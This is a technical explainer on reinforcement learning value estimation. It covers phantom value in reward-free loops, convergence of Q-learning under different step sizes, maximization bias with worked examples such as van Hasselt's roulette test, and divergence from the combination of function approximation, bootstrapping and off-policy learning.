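The same idea works in larger problems. *Bayesian Learning for the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Ho, Singh and Guo, 2026) restates in terms of rewards a theorem that Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis published in 1991. It applies to finite, undiscounted problems with a reward-free terminal state whose value is fixed at 0. The Bellman equation has exactly one solution if some policy is certain to reach the terminal state from every state, and if every policy that lacks this guarantee has a value of minus infinity from at least one state. Staying in a reward-free loop forever has a value of 0, which violates the second condition. A negative reward on every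 step makes that value minus infinity, as the condition requires.

The charge removes phantom value slowly. With $b = 1$, $c = 0.01$ and a starting estimate of 10, value iteration lowers the estimate by 0.01 per sweep and needs 900 sweeps to reach 1. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansen, 2012) describes the general difficulty. If two estimates are both well above what the exit gives, a sweep lowers them by the same amount and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Value iteration still reaches the right answer, but the convergence proof does not guarantee that the error shrinks by a fixed proportion per sweep.

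The charge also changes the problem. When leaving costs 1 and staying is free, the best policy is to stay forever, but any charge for staying, however small, makes leaving the best policy. Bertsekas proves that, as the charge shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the best value among proper policies, even where a policy that never stops would do better. Francis-Staite (2022), in *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments*, regards free loops as unrealistic in many applications because actions usually take at least some time, and on that view the charge corrects an omission in the model.

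Formal verification has a way to correct these loops without penalizing each step. A verifier may have to compute, without discounting, the probability that a system reaches some target state. If it starts with an upper estimate of 1 everywhere, the estimate can stay at 1 throughout a loop. *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019) attributes this to overestimated values inside the loop, which mask the values outside it. The paper's solution, called deflating, lowers the estimates inside the loop to the value of the best exit. In the one-state loop, this sets $V$ to $b$ in a single step. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) proves that upper estimates with deflation converge to the true values in games where two players move at the same time. The method has to find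 the loops first, which is much easier when the transitions are known than when they must be learned from experience.

### Why discounting leaves one solution

The other repair is a discount factor below 1. The equation for the loop becomes

$$V = \max(b,\; \gamma V)$$

If $b$ is 0 or more, the only solution is again $V = b$. A positive $V$ is larger than $\gamma V$, so it can satisfy the equation only if it equals $b$.

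For a negative $b$, the only solution is $V = 0$, the value of staying forever, so the two repairs disagree when leaving has a cost. Hansen counts this as a drawback of discounting, because an endless cycle can have a lower discounted cost than reaching the goal. For example, if each step in a loop costs 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.99, staying forever has a total discounted cost of 1. An agent would then never leave at a cost of 2, although without discounting it should.

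The argument for a single solution extends to any finite table with any rewards. Let $T$ stand for one sweep of value iteration, and let $V$ and $W$ be two tables of estimates for the same problem. For any given action, both tables use the same reward, so the results differ only through the discounted estimates of the next state. These differ by at most $\gamma$ times the largest difference between the tables. Taking the best action in each table cannot widen the gap any further, so

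$$\max_s |TV(s) - TW(s)| \;\le\; \gamma \max_s |V(s) - W(s)|$$

An operation that shrinks every gap in this way is a *contraction*. If both tables satisfy the Bellman equation, a sweep changes neither of them, so the largest gap between them is at most $\gamma$ times itself. If $\gamma$ is below 1, that gap must be zero and the tables are identical. If $\gamma$ equals 1, the inequality implies only that the gap does not grow.

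Hansen describes a standard way to convert a discounted problem into an undiscounted one that ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step. At a discount factor of 0.99, an episode then lasts 100 steps on average, whatever the agent does. No policy can stay in a loop forever, so every policy is proper.

With infinitely many states, the Bellman equation can have false solutions even when the process is certain to end. In an example from Bertsekas, the state is a number $x$. At each step it becomes $x/\alpha$ with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise the process ends. There are no costs, so the true value is 0 everywhere, but any multiple of $|x|$ also solves the Bellman equation. With $\alpha = 0.9$, this is the endless corridor again, except that a 10 per cent chance of ending replaces the discount factor. The contraction argument excludes such solutions only if the estimates are bounded,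 as they always are in a finite table.

Approximate agreement is much weaker evidence, because small gaps add up in a table just as a network's residuals do. Hansen gives the standard bound for discounted problems: the largest error is at most the largest gap between an estimate and its target, divided by $1-\gamma$. The one-state loop with $b = 0$ reaches this bound. At a discount factor of 0.999, an estimate of 10 has a target of 9.99, so the error of 10 is 1,000 times the gap of 0.01.

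### How fast unsupported value fades

The contraction argument shows where the estimates end up, but an agent that learns from experience may take a very long time to get there. Suppose it uses Q-learning in the loop and keeps staying, because staying has the highest estimate. The target is then $\gamma$ times that same estimate, and the update becomes

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(\gamma Q - Q) = \big[1 - \alpha(1-\gamma)\big]\,Q$$

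*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same factor for a state that the agent can never leave. With a step size of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, each update removes a thousandth of the estimate. Halving it takes about 693 updates, compared with about 7 if the target were 0. Because the estimate bootstraps on itself, it fades roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ times more slowly, or 100 times here. Starting from 10, the estimate takes about 2,300 updates to fall to 1. If the state had an exit with a reward of 1, staying would look better than leaving until then.

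The step size can slow this down much further. A common choice is $1/n$ on the $n$-th update, which makes the estimate a plain average of all its targets so far. This choice satisfies the conditions of the Q-learning convergence theorem. In the loop, however, the targets are slightly reduced copies of the estimate's own past values, so the average keeps including the old inflated numbers. After $n$ updates, the share of the original estimate that remains is

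$$\prod_{k=1}^{n}\Big(1 - \frac{1-\gamma}{k}\Big) \approx \frac{n^{-(1-\gamma)}}{\Gamma(\gamma)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which is close to 1 for discount factors near 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, about 55 per cent of the estimate remains after 100,000 updates.

| Step size | Discount factor | Left after 1,000 updates | Left after 100,000 updates | Updates needed to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
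| 0.1 | 0.99 | 37% | almost nothing | 693 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.7% | almost nothing | 138 |
| $1/n$ | 0.95 | 69% | 55% | about 560,000 |
| $1/(1+(1-\gamma)n)$ | 0.95 | 2% | 0.02% | 20 |

Reducing the estimate to a tenth with a step size of $1/n$ would take about $5 \times 10^{19}$ updates. *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) proved that the time Q-learning needs with this step size can grow exponentially in $1/(1-\gamma)$, and gave a simple example showing that this growth is inherent to the step size. With steps that shrink more slowly, such as $1/n^{0.8}$, the growth is only polynomial. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) also obtains polynomial growth, using the step size in the last row of the table, which takes the discount factor into account. In the loop, that step size leaves exactly $1/(1+(1-\gamma)n)$ of the initial estimate after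 $n$ updates.

A constant step size can also be too small for the length of training. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) analyses a problem in which all estimates start at 0, so the initial error is an underestimate, but it shrinks as an overestimate would. After $T$ updates with a step size below $1/((1-\gamma)T)$, at least 13 per cent of the initial error remains. For 10,000 updates at a discount factor of 0.99, that threshold is 0.01. In the one-state loop, a step size of exactly 0.01 would leave 37 per cent of the initial error.

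Large constant step sizes shrink the initial error quickly but keep the estimates noisy. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LD2Z learning rate and its generalization* studies one compromise, reducing the step size linearly to zero over a planned number of updates. With a starting step size of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, this schedule leaves under 1 per cent of the loop's initial estimate after 10,000 updates.

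These counts include only updates to the loop's own entries, and an entry that training never updates doesn't fade. With continued updates, reward-free value in a discounted table fades unless something keeps renewing it. Random payouts can renew it, which is part of why the inflated roulette values in van Hasselt's experiment barely fall. In a neural network, an update can raise its own target by more than discounting removes, so the value grows.

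## How taking the maximum turns random error into value

Q-learning can renew fading value because its target uses the largest of several estimates. The largest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, even when each one is correct on average. This upward error is called the *maximization bias*. Bootstrapping copies it into the estimates for earlier states, where the next maximum adds to it.

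### Why the largest estimate is too high

Suppose an agent has estimates $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ for $n$ actions with true values $\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_n$, and each estimate is correct on average, so $\mathbb{E}[X_i] = \mu_i$. The largest estimate is never smaller than any particular one:

$$\max_i X_i \ge X_j \quad \text{for every } j$$

Averaging both sides gives $\mathbb{E}[\max_i X_i] \ge \mu_j$. Since this holds for every $j$, it holds for the action with the largest true value:

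$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i X_i\big] \;\ge\; \max_i \mu_i$$

The Bellman equation for the best policy needs the quantity on the right, but Q-learning computes the maximum inside the average on the left. The left side is larger if chance ever puts another action's estimate above the best action's. Otherwise, the two sides are equal.

For example, suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 or −1. The larger of the two is 1 with probability 3/4, so on average it is 0.5.

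*Self-correcting Q-Learning* (Zhu and Rigotti, 2021) points to work on the same bias outside reinforcement learning, in economics, decision making and auctions. In auctions it is called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize's value the most.

### The overestimate in one update

Thrun and Schwartz calculated the size of the bias for an agent that uses function approximation. They assumed that all $n$ actions in the next state have the same true value, and that the approximator adds an independent error, uniformly distributed between $-e$ and $e$, to each action's estimate.

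To find the average of the largest error, write each error as $2eU - e$, where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. All $n$ of these random numbers are below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the average of the largest is

$$\int_0^1 (1-u^n)\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

Converting back to errors gives

$$c = 2e\,\frac{n}{n+1} - e = e\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

The target multiplies the next state's estimate by the discount factor, so one update overestimates by $\gamma c$ on average. With a single action, $c$ is zero because there is nothing to choose from. With two actions it is $e/3$, and it approaches $e$ as the number of actions grows. If the actions have different true values, the average overestimate is between 0 and $\gamma c$.

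### A world without reward

Suppose no action ever gives a reward, so every true value is 0. In every state the agent has four actions, each leading to another state of the same kind. The discount factor is 0.9 and all estimates start at 0. Whenever the agent reads the four estimates for a next state, each reading has a fresh error between −1 and 1.

A table without rewards would stay at zero, but a neural network's approximation could supply such errors.

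Here $c$ is $1 \times 3/5 = 0.6$. In the first sweep, the largest of the four readings averages 0.6, so the average target is $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. Suppose that each sweep moves every estimate to its average target. In the second sweep the readings centre on 0.54, the largest averages 1.14, and the target is 1.026. In general, an estimate of $v$ becomes

$$v \leftarrow \gamma(v + c)$$

The estimate reaches about 3.5 after ten sweeps and approaches

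$$\frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma} = \frac{0.54}{0.1} = 5.4$$

At 5.4, discounting removes 0.54 per sweep, a tenth of the estimate, and taking the maximum adds the same amount back, so the average temporal-difference error is zero and learning stops. An estimate that started at 10 would fall to 5.4 and stay there. All of it is phantom value, and it is more than five times the largest possible error in any single reading. At a discount factor of 0.99, the same errors produce an estimate of 59.4.

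| Number of actions | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 33.0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 5.4 | 59.4 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 7.4 | 81.0 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 8.8 | 97.0 |

These figures are slightly low for an agent that learns from single noisy targets. Its stored estimates for the four actions would also differ by chance, and that variation would raise the expected maximum further.

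### When the bias hides a real reward

In a world without reward, the bias can't lead to a bad choice, because all choices are equally good. Thrun and Schwartz asked when it would make an agent fail at a task with rewards. In their analysis, moves have predictable results, and the only reward is 1 for entering a goal. For a greedy agent to reach the goal, the estimates along the best path have to rise towards it.

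Suppose every estimate on the path picks up the full overestimate. The last move has an estimate of 1, the move before it $\gamma(1+c)$, and so on backwards with the same rule as in the reward-free world. The estimates rise towards the goal only if

$$\gamma \le \frac{1}{1+c}$$

This is the same as requiring that $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$, the level that phantom value reaches on its own, not exceed the reward of 1. With four actions and errors up to 1, the largest workable discount factor is 0.625. At a discount factor of 0.9, the estimates going backward from the last move are 1, 1.44, 1.84 and 2.19, so an agent that follows them moves away from the goal.

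Much smaller errors can also cause trouble if the path is long. In their second case, Thrun and Schwartz assume that every learned estimate is correct except the one for the first move, which is too high by $\gamma c$. The correct estimates for the first two moves of a path of length $L$ differ by only $\gamma^{L-1}(1-\gamma)$. For 60 steps and a discount factor of 0.9, that is about 0.0002, and any larger overestimate puts the estimates in the wrong order. Choosing the best discount factor allows larger errors, but with five actions and 60 steps they still have to stay below 0.0094, under 1 per cent of the goal's reward. For 1,000 steps the limit is 0.00055.

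The discount factor also has to stay within a limited range, because neighbouring estimates are nearly equal if it is too high and all distant estimates are close to zero if it is too low. With five actions and errors of up to 0.025, a path of 23 steps needs a discount factor between about 0.944 and 0.964, and no discount factor works for longer paths.

These bounds apply to an unfavourable case, in which all actions in a state are equally good and the errors are independent. They give conditions under which to expect failure, but they do not prove that Q-learning fails. Thrun and Schwartz acknowledge that a network's errors are generally not independent and that the effect of this is hard to quantify.

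Thrun and Schwartz compared six function approximators on the simulated robot, which had five actions and sensed the distance and direction of a goal and an obstacle. The best approximator stores past examples and fits a local polynomial to those near the current state. Averaged over eight runs, it learned the task at lower discount factors but failed completely at 0.98 and above. By their first bound, errors of about 0.03 would be enough to cause failure at 0.98 if every estimate picked up the full bias.

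Two of the other approximators never did better than random. A third, a network with linear output units, reached a mediocre level for a small range of discount factors, and its learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more. Thrun and Schwartz attribute the failures to overestimation after inspecting the values during learning. They did not test whether removing the maximum would prevent the failures, so other problems with networks may have contributed. A high discount factor also slows learning, which could explain part of the failure at 0.98.

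### Roulette

Random rewards can produce the same bias in an ordinary table, with no approximation error. Van Hasselt tested this with roulette. The agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away, which ends the game with a reward of 0. Almost every bet loses about 5 cents on average, and one loses about 8 cents. After a bet, the agent returns to the same state. The best policy is to walk away at once, so the true value of a typical bet is about −0.05.

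The estimates started at 0, the discount factor was 0.95, and each trial updated all 171 actions once. After 100,000 trials, Q-learning's estimates for every bet were between 22.63 and 22.67 dollars with a step size of $1/n$, and between 9.58 and 9.64 dollars with a step size of $1/n^{0.8}$.

The narrow range shows that the problem is not a few lucky bets with extreme estimates. With a step size of $1/n$, each estimate is the plain average of its targets, which splits into two parts:

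$$Q_n(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(a) \;+\; 0.95 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a'} Q_{i-1}(a')$$

The first part is the bet's own average result, which is within a few cents of −0.05 after 100,000 trials. The second part is an average of past maxima, and it is the same for all bets because they all lead back to the same state. Nearly all of the 22.65 dollars therefore comes from the second part.

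The first few trials produce large maxima. A winning one-dollar bet on a single number earns 35 dollars. At least one of the 38 numbers will probably win in the first trial, and that bet's estimate is then 35. In the second trial, this one win adds $0.95 \times 35 = 33.25$ to every bet's target, so even a bet that loses both times ends up with an estimate of 15.6.

Later payouts continue to add to this, by smaller amounts. After 10,000 trials, the luckiest single-number bet typically still has an average profit of about 7 cents, and taking the maximum counts this as profit available on every spin. The luckiest bet usually shows an average loss only after roughly 50,000 trials. By then the inflated maxima have been averaged into the estimates, which shrink so slowly at a step size of $1/n$ that halving them would take about a million times as many trials.

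The step size of $1/n^{0.8}$ gives recent targets more weight than $1/n$ does, so old values fade faster. In a reward-free loop with the same discount factor, it would leave about a tenth of the starting estimate after 100,000 updates, compared with 55 per cent for $1/n$. The roulette estimates fall by less than that, probably because larger steps also leave more payout noise in the table.

The test updated every bet equally often, which an agent that chooses its own actions would not do. Van Hasselt points out that an agent that usually acts greedily tries overestimated actions more often, which can reduce the overestimation. In a second test, such an agent moved around a grid of nine squares, where every step before the goal gave a reward of −12 or 10 with equal probability and the goal gave 5. The bias was still large enough to make Q-learning perform poorly.

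### Why this differs from useful optimism

The roulette test shows how maximization bias differs from optimistic starting values. Van Hasselt notes that the starting estimate of 0 was already optimistic, since no bet has a true value above 0. With ordinary optimism, trying a bet should have lowered its estimate towards −0.05. Instead, the estimates rose far above 0 and were still far above it after 100,000 trials of each bet.

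All 170 bets also ended up with nearly the same estimate, so the main effect on behaviour is that every bet looks better than walking away, even though walking away is the correct choice. Van Hasselt treats maximization bias and optimistic starting values as separate matters, and a designer can add optimistic starting values to an algorithm whether or not it has the bias.

### What makes the bias larger

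The bias is largest when several actions are about equally good. Suppose there are two actions, the errors are uniform between −1 and 1, and the better action is worth $\Delta$ more than the other, where $\Delta$ is at most 2. The average overestimate of the larger value, before discounting, is

$$\frac{(2-\Delta)^3}{24}$$

The bias is 0.33 for a tie, 0.14 for a gap of 0.5 and 0.04 for a gap of 1. At a gap of 2 the error ranges no longer overlap, so the better action always has the higher estimate and the bias is zero. Thrun and Schwartz expect large biases in fine-grained navigation, where many movements lead to nearly equally good places, and smaller ones in board games, which often have only a few good moves.

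The bias also grows with the number of actions, by an amount that depends on how the errors are distributed. Uniform errors are bounded, so the largest can never exceed $e$. Normally distributed errors are unbounded, and their expected maximum keeps growing slowly as actions are added. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the same bias in decision making, gives a bias of about 0.85 standard deviations for 3 equally good options and about 2 for 30.

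The bias is proportional to the size of the errors, provided the gaps between the true values scale with them. Both random rewards and random transitions can cause these errors. The bias depends on how much the errors differ between actions. If a network's estimates for all four actions in a state are off by the same random amount, the maximum picks the same action as it would without the error, and the error averages out to zero over many updates. Partly shared errors therefore produce a smaller bias than the formula for independent errors gives.

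One update adds at most $\gamma c$ of bias, but over repeated updates the total can reach $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1.

In *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022) varied some of these factors without changing the maximum. In van Hasselt's grid, where the correct value of the starting square is 0.36, ordinary Q-learning with a shrinking step size gave an average estimate of about 14.75. With a constant step size of 0.05, the estimate was only about 0.1 too high. Averaging the rewards over time before using them in the target removed most of the noise but left the estimate 1.4 too low. Lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.6 left it 1.25 too high, though a lower discount factor can also change which policy is best. Wagenbach and Sabatelli picked the best setting of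 each factor for this grid and call their results preliminary, so the same settings may not work elsewhere.

They also trained a deep Q-network to balance a pole on a moving cart, a task that gives a reward of 1 per step for up to 200 steps. At a discount factor of 0.999, the best possible value at the start is about 181, but the network's estimate was about 1,640, which is 1,459 too high. That estimate is also above 1,000, the highest possible return at this discount factor even if the episode never ended. Lowering the discount factor to 0.97 reduced the excess to 3.5, and the agent balanced the pole equally well. Nothing in this task is random, so the errors must come from the network and its training.

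### Why the bias disappears in tables but can remain slow

When Q-learning stores its values in a table, the bias is temporary, because the estimates converge to the true values under the conditions of Watkins and Dayan. As the agent tries each action more often, the random errors average out, and taking the maximum adds less bias. With a function approximator, the bias may never vanish. Thrun and Schwartz expect it to fade for methods that keep storing new examples, but think that a network of fixed size is likely to retain some minimum error. In the reward-free world with four actions, fresh errors of a constant size keep the estimate at 5.4 forever.

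When value estimates are stored in a table, how quickly the bias vanishes depends on whether actions are tied for best. If one action is clearly best, its estimate eventually stays above the others, and taking the maximum is the same as reading that estimate. *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to compare Q-learning with Double Q-learning, a variant designed to avoid the bias. The paper assumes a single best policy, convergence of both methods and suitable step sizes. Under these assumptions, the two methods have the same average squared error in the long run if Double Q-learning uses twice the step size and averages its two sets of estimates. The bias then affects only the period before the best action's estimate has separated from the rest.

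If two actions have exactly the same true value, their estimates never separate reliably. The maximum is always whichever estimate is higher by chance, so the bias shrinks only as fast as the noise does. When the estimates are averages of independent results, reducing the noise to a tenth takes a hundred times as many samples.

*Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* uses a tie of this kind to prove that Q-learning is slower than it needs to be. The paper asks how many samples a method needs to bring every estimate within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the correct value in the hardest problem of a given size. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers are

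$$\frac{|S|}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{with one action}, \qquad \frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{with two or more}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With one action there is no maximum to take, and Q-learning becomes temporal-difference learning, whose sample count is the lowest possible for any method. With two or more actions, the lowest possible count still has the third power of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and other methods achieve it, but Q-learning needs the fourth. At a discount factor of 0.99, that additional factor is 100.

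The hard problem has four states. In one of them, the agent can choose between two identical actions. Each gives a reward of 1 and then either returns the agent to the same state or, with a small probability, leads to a state with no reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, each action has a true value of 75. Choosing the higher of the two noisy estimates creates a positive bias, which bootstrapping feeds back into both estimates.

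The proof uses the tied state for intermediate step sizes, which achieve the best known guarantee. For very small and very large step sizes, it uses a different state, which has only one action, so the maximum does not cause the slowness there. The result also concerns the worst case, so the fourth power does not predict how many samples Q-learning needs on a problem with no near ties, which could be much easier.

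### The optimizer's curse and shrinking the estimates

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is correct on average, the chosen project will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because a project is more likely to be chosen when its estimate happens to be too high. In the paper's simplest example, three projects are all worth 0 and the estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst overestimates the chosen project by 0.85 on average. As in Q-learning, the problem is smaller when the options are further apart. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the simulated figures because of a programming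 error, but this pattern remained.

An analyst who makes one decision suffers the disappointment once. Q-learning uses the highest estimate as part of the next target, so the error can accumulate over repeated updates to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the error from a single update, or 10 times at a discount factor of 0.9.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the estimates, the analyst describes how the true values are likely to be distributed, which is the *prior*. After seeing the estimates, the analyst uses Bayes' rule to compute the average true value of each project given all the evidence, then compares the projects by these averages. If the prior has mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and an estimate $X$ has an independent normal error with variance $\sigma^2$, the adjusted value under a normal prior is

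$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(X-m)$$

This adjustment moves each estimate towards the prior mean, and noisier estimates move further. If the prior and the estimation error have equal variances, an estimate of 2 and a prior mean of 0 give an adjusted value of 1. The adjustment removes the expected disappointment because, given all the estimates, the average true value of whichever project the analyst picks equals its adjusted value. This requires an accurate prior. If the prior mean is too high, some of the disappointment remains, and if it is too low, the analyst undervalues good projects.

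If every project has the same prior and error distribution, the adjustment does not change the ranking. It still lowers the winner's estimated value, which Q-learning would pass on to earlier states. If some estimates are noisier than others, the ranking can also change, with an uncertain project falling behind a well-studied one that had a slightly lower estimate.

Suppose the designer of a roulette-playing agent knows that one-dollar casino bets lose about 5 cents on average, and expects the average loss to vary by about a cent between bets. The result of a single-number bet has a standard deviation of 5.76 dollars. If the errors were normally distributed, the formula would give a single result a weight of about three in a million. A win of 35 dollars would then raise the estimate by a hundredth of a cent, and the maximum would stay at 0, the value of walking away.

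A hierarchical Bayesian analysis estimates the spread of the true values from the estimates themselves, so the designer does not always have to supply the prior. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this method, as did an article that the post's author co-wrote and published a year later. If the average results of 170 bets differ by no more than chance would produce, the analysis treats the bets as about equally good and moves all their estimates close to a common mean.

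Thrun and Schwartz proposed two similar but simpler remedies: estimating the overestimation and subtracting it from the reward for every action, or training the function approximator to predict low values where it has few examples. Both require some knowledge of the errors, and van Hasselt notes that the errors' effect on the maximum depends on the number of actions and on distributions of rewards and transitions that the agent does not know. Bootstrapping makes this harder, because an estimate also inherits errors from the estimates in its targets. In roulette, the bets' average results were accurate to within a few cents after 100,000 trials, but their estimates were all more than 22 dollars too high. A correction based on the differences between the bets would have missed nearly all of that excess, because it was the same for every bet.

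## How generalization lets a value raise its own target

In roulette, random payouts caused errors in the estimates, and taking the maximum turned those errors into phantom value. A neural network can produce phantom value without randomness or a maximum. All states share the network's weights, so an update that raises one estimate can also raise its target. If the target rises more than the estimate does, each update widens the gap between them, and the values grow.

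### Two states that share a weight

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published a small example of this in 1997. It has two states and a single adjustable weight $w$. The estimated value is $w$ for the first state and $2w$ for the second. The agent moves from the first state to the second, and no step gives a reward. Both true values are therefore 0, and the estimates are correct when $w = 0$.

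Suppose training uses only the step from the first state to the second. The target for the first state's estimate is $0 + \gamma \cdot 2w$. With a parameterized function, temporal-difference learning changes each weight by the step size, times the temporal-difference error, times the estimate's sensitivity to that weight (how fast the estimate rises as the weight rises). The first state's estimate is $w$ itself, so its sensitivity is 1 and the update is

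$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(2\gamma w - w) = \big[1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\big]\,w$$

At any discount factor above 0.5, the bracket is larger than 1 and $w$ moves away from 0. With a step size of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.098.

| Updates | First state's estimate | Its target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 1.07 | 2.12 | 1.05 |
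| 100 | 115 | 227 | 113 |
| 200 | 1.32 million | 2.61 million | 1.29 million |

One update raises the first state's estimate by $0.098w$, but it raises the target by about $0.194w$, because the second state's estimate rises twice as much as the first's. If the estimates were stored separately in a table, the same update would leave the second state's estimate unchanged, and the first state's estimate would settle at 0.99 times the second's.

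All the value in the last row comes from the initial 0.01. If the values were stored in a table, the total weight on initial numbers could not exceed 1, but here it is 107 after 50 updates and keeps growing. The direction of growth depends on the starting number. From −0.01, the estimates fall towards minus infinity, so they are very wrong but contain no phantom value.

### Why training on the second state can stop the growth

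The second state's estimate keeps rising because no update ever compares it with what follows. Suppose the agent stays in the second state with probability 0.9 and the episode otherwise ends. The average target for the estimate of $2w$ is then $0.99 \times 0.9 \times 2w \approx 1.78w$, so each update there would shrink $w$, multiplying it by about 0.956 on average.

An agent that learns from its own path spends an average of ten steps in the second state for every step in the first. An episode with ten such steps multiplies $w$ by $1.098 \times 0.956^{10}$, or about 0.70, so the phantom value shrinks by about 30 per cent.

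If training instead updates both states equally often, each pair of updates multiplies $w$ by $1.098 \times 0.956 = 1.05$, so the value still grows. Stopping the growth here takes at least three updates of the second state for every update of the first. In their study of Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues note that equal updating in this example is still off-policy, because the agent's own path would visit the second state more often, and that $w$ still diverges if the discount factor is high enough.

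*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) uses an example with two states and no rewards, where the second state always leads back to itself. The correct weight of 0 is an equilibrium because training there changes nothing. But under off-policy updates it is repelling, meaning that any small departure from it grows.

### The deadly triad

In their reinforcement learning textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the *deadly triad*. In the two-state example, removing any one stops the growth. With a table, updating the first state's value cannot change its target. Without bootstrapping, the target is the observed return of 0, so each update multiplies $w$ by 0.9. If the agent trains on each state as often as it visits that state, the updates in the second state outweigh those in the first.

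Learning can diverge even without deep networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites Baird's 1995 counterexample as the classic case. It is a small, carefully constructed process in which temporal-difference learning diverges with a value function that is linear in its weights. DQN combines all three ingredients.

DQN computes its targets from an older copy of the weights, which slows the growth in the two-state example but doesn't stop it. While the copy holds a fixed weight $w'$, the main weight approaches $1.98w'$, so the value grows by a factor of at most 1.98 with each copy. If training copies the weights every 625 updates, $w$ needs about 27 copies, or 17,000 updates, to go from 0.01 to a million, compared with 198 updates without a separate copy.

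*Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a provably stable version of Q-learning with linear function approximation. This version combines a target network with truncation, which limits how large the values can get. The guarantee holds only up to an error that depends on how well the linear function can represent the true values.

A more flexible function can also recover by itself. Van Hasselt and colleagues changed the estimates to $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$ and trained both $w$ and $u$. With $w$ alone, the second estimate is always twice the first, but $u$ allows this ratio to change. When they trained both states equally often, the estimates at first seemed to diverge but then converged to 0.

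### Soft divergence in Atari games

The same rise and recovery were common in the 2018 Atari experiments. The paper's term *soft divergence* covers any estimate larger in magnitude than the ceiling of 100, even without a sudden rise or a recovery.

Rawat describes soft divergence as a temporary rise of more than 10 per cent in the value estimates, followed by recovery. This differs from the paper's description. An estimate that goes from 5 to 6 and back would count only under Rawat's, and one that stays at 500 would count only under the paper's. Rawat also reports that soft divergence occurred in most DQN runs, but the paper's rate of 61 per cent is for plain Q-learning targets, which take both the best action and its value from the network being trained. DQN normally uses a target network, and runs with one were among the most stable.

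Van Hasselt and colleagues varied each part of the triad to see how it affected the rate of soft divergence. Using more real rewards in each target, which reduces bootstrapping, had the largest effect. They made learning more off-policy through *prioritized replay*, which trains more often on transitions with large temporal-difference errors. The strongest prioritization raised the rate from 52 to 77 per cent for plain Q-learning, and from 2 to 23 per cent for a double estimator that reads values from a target network.

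Plain Q-learning diverged softly in 53 per cent of runs with small networks and 67 per cent of runs with larger ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought larger networks would behave more like tables, with less unwanted generalization. The larger networks still scored better in the games, so the extra instability did not cancel out their benefits.

Another comparison separated the effect of feedback from that of maximization bias. A variant that reduces the bias but still reads values from the network being trained diverged softly in 33 per cent of runs. Double Q-learning with a separate target network, which corrects for both problems, still diverged softly in about 10 per cent. The bias and the feedback therefore both contribute to soft divergence.

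The paper found no unbounded growth in these runs, but this is weak evidence that it cannot happen. The paper counts growth as unbounded only if it produces invalid numbers in the computer's arithmetic. Values can grow steadily for a long time without producing any, and each run covered only about 20 million frames of play.

### Self-excitation in neural networks

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, extended the two-state calculation to neural networks that learn from a fixed dataset. They call the feedback *self-excitation*.

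Let $x$ stand for a state together with an action, and let $\phi(x)$ be the list of sensitivities of the estimate $Q(x)$ to every weight in the network. When an update raises $Q(x)$, it also changes the estimate for another input $x'$. The size of that change is proportional to

$$G(x', x) = \phi(x') \cdot \phi(x)$$

which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. This quantity is the *neural tangent kernel*. In the two-state example the sensitivities are 1 and 2, so training on the first state moves the first estimate in proportion to 1 and the second in proportion to 2.

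For a whole dataset, let $X$ be the recorded states and actions, and let $X^*$ be the next states paired with the actions that have the highest estimates there. Let $u$ be the list of gaps between estimates and targets. One small update on the whole dataset changes the gaps to

$$u \leftarrow (I + \alpha A)\,u, \qquad A = \gamma\, G(X^*, X) - G(X, X)$$

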